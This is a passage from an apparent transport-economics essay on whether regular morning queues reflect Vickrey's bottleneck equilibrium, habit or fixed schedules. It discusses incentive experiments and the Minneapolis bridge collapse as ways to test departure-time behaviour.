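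Smaller swings are harder to rule out. In the earlier example of a queue with an excess wait of up to 3 minutes, a road authority that recorded only the average wait for arrivals between minutes −80 and −20 would see an excess of half a minute. An accident or a wet morning could easily change the average by more than that. The disturbance could also drift towards earlier arrivals for some time without changing the average.

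As in the simulation with language-model agents, researchers can learn little about departures from counts at the bottleneck while there is a queue. To observe departures, they need counts upstream of the queue, travel times for each part of the rush hour, or records of individual trips.

Adjusting for weekday and season could remove some of the fluctuations that a study of stability is meant to detect. If departures cycled every five working days, each Tuesday would resemble the last, so the cycle would look like an ordinary weekday effect. A slow drift over several months could look like a change of season. Such cycles and drifts probably do not explain most of the regularity, since offices and schools have real weekly timetables, but researchers cannot distinguish the two explanations using the adjusted figures.

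### Steady traffic without the model's equilibrium

Habit alone could keep traffic regular, and some evidence suggests that drivers' habits are strong. *Experimental Economics and Choice in Transportation* (Dixit, Ortmann and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in Copenhagen in which about 400 volunteers were given a budget and paid varying charges from it for their usual car trips. The researchers reported that participants were considerably inflexible about their driving habits and unaware of alternatives.

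People do change their travel behaviour when the reward is large enough. In a 13-week Dutch experiment that Dixit and colleagues also review, 341 commuters could earn €3 to €7 for each rush-hour trip they avoided, and their behaviour changed significantly. At a company in Bangalore, employees who arrived early could win cash in a weekly draw. Over six months, the number of bus commuters who arrived before nine rose by almost 30 per cent.

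These experiments do not show that commuters pursue small savings, because the rewards were large. For someone who values an hour in traffic at €10, even €3 is worth 18 minutes of queueing, much more than most people could save by leaving slightly earlier or later. Volunteers may also be more flexible than other commuters, because people who can easily change their hours have the most to gain from signing up. The results are compatible with models of bounded rationality, in which people respond to large rewards but ignore a difference of 3 minutes.

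Fixed schedules could also keep traffic regular. Someone whose shift starts at seven, or who drops a child at school on the way to work, may have little choice about when to leave. Such people form a steady base of traffic, and only the remaining commuters are playing Vickrey's game.

A queue that repeats every morning matches the model's equilibrium only if it has the right shape. If all commuters want to arrive when work starts, then under Small's estimates the wait should rise by 0.61 minutes for each minute of arrival time before work starts and fall by 2.38 minutes for each minute after it. A queue with a peak wait of 30 minutes would then take about 49 minutes to build up and 13 minutes to clear. If the queue on some road cleared as slowly as it built up, the standard model with these preferences would be wrong about that road, even if the queue were the same every morning.

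Differences among commuters make this test much less decisive. If everyone arrives exactly when they want to, nobody gains by changing as long as travel time never rises faster than their β or falls faster than their γ. An analyst who is free to assume any desired arrival times could therefore interpret almost any pattern of gradually changing travel times as an equilibrium. To rule this out, researchers need independent information about when people want to arrive, such as their working hours.

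A disruption can be more informative than many ordinary days because it moves traffic away from its usual pattern. In Minneapolis, a motorway bridge over the Mississippi collapsed in August 2007 and its replacement opened the following year, so drivers had to adjust twice. If the original pattern was a globally stable equilibrium, traffic should return to it once the road is restored, provided other conditions are the same. Habit and tolerance allow traffic to settle into a new pattern instead. But losing a bridge mainly makes people change routes, and theory already predicts that route choices converge under gradual adjustment. A better test for departure times would be a temporary change in working hours for commuters who use a road with a single bottleneck, with records of when each left home before, during and after the change.
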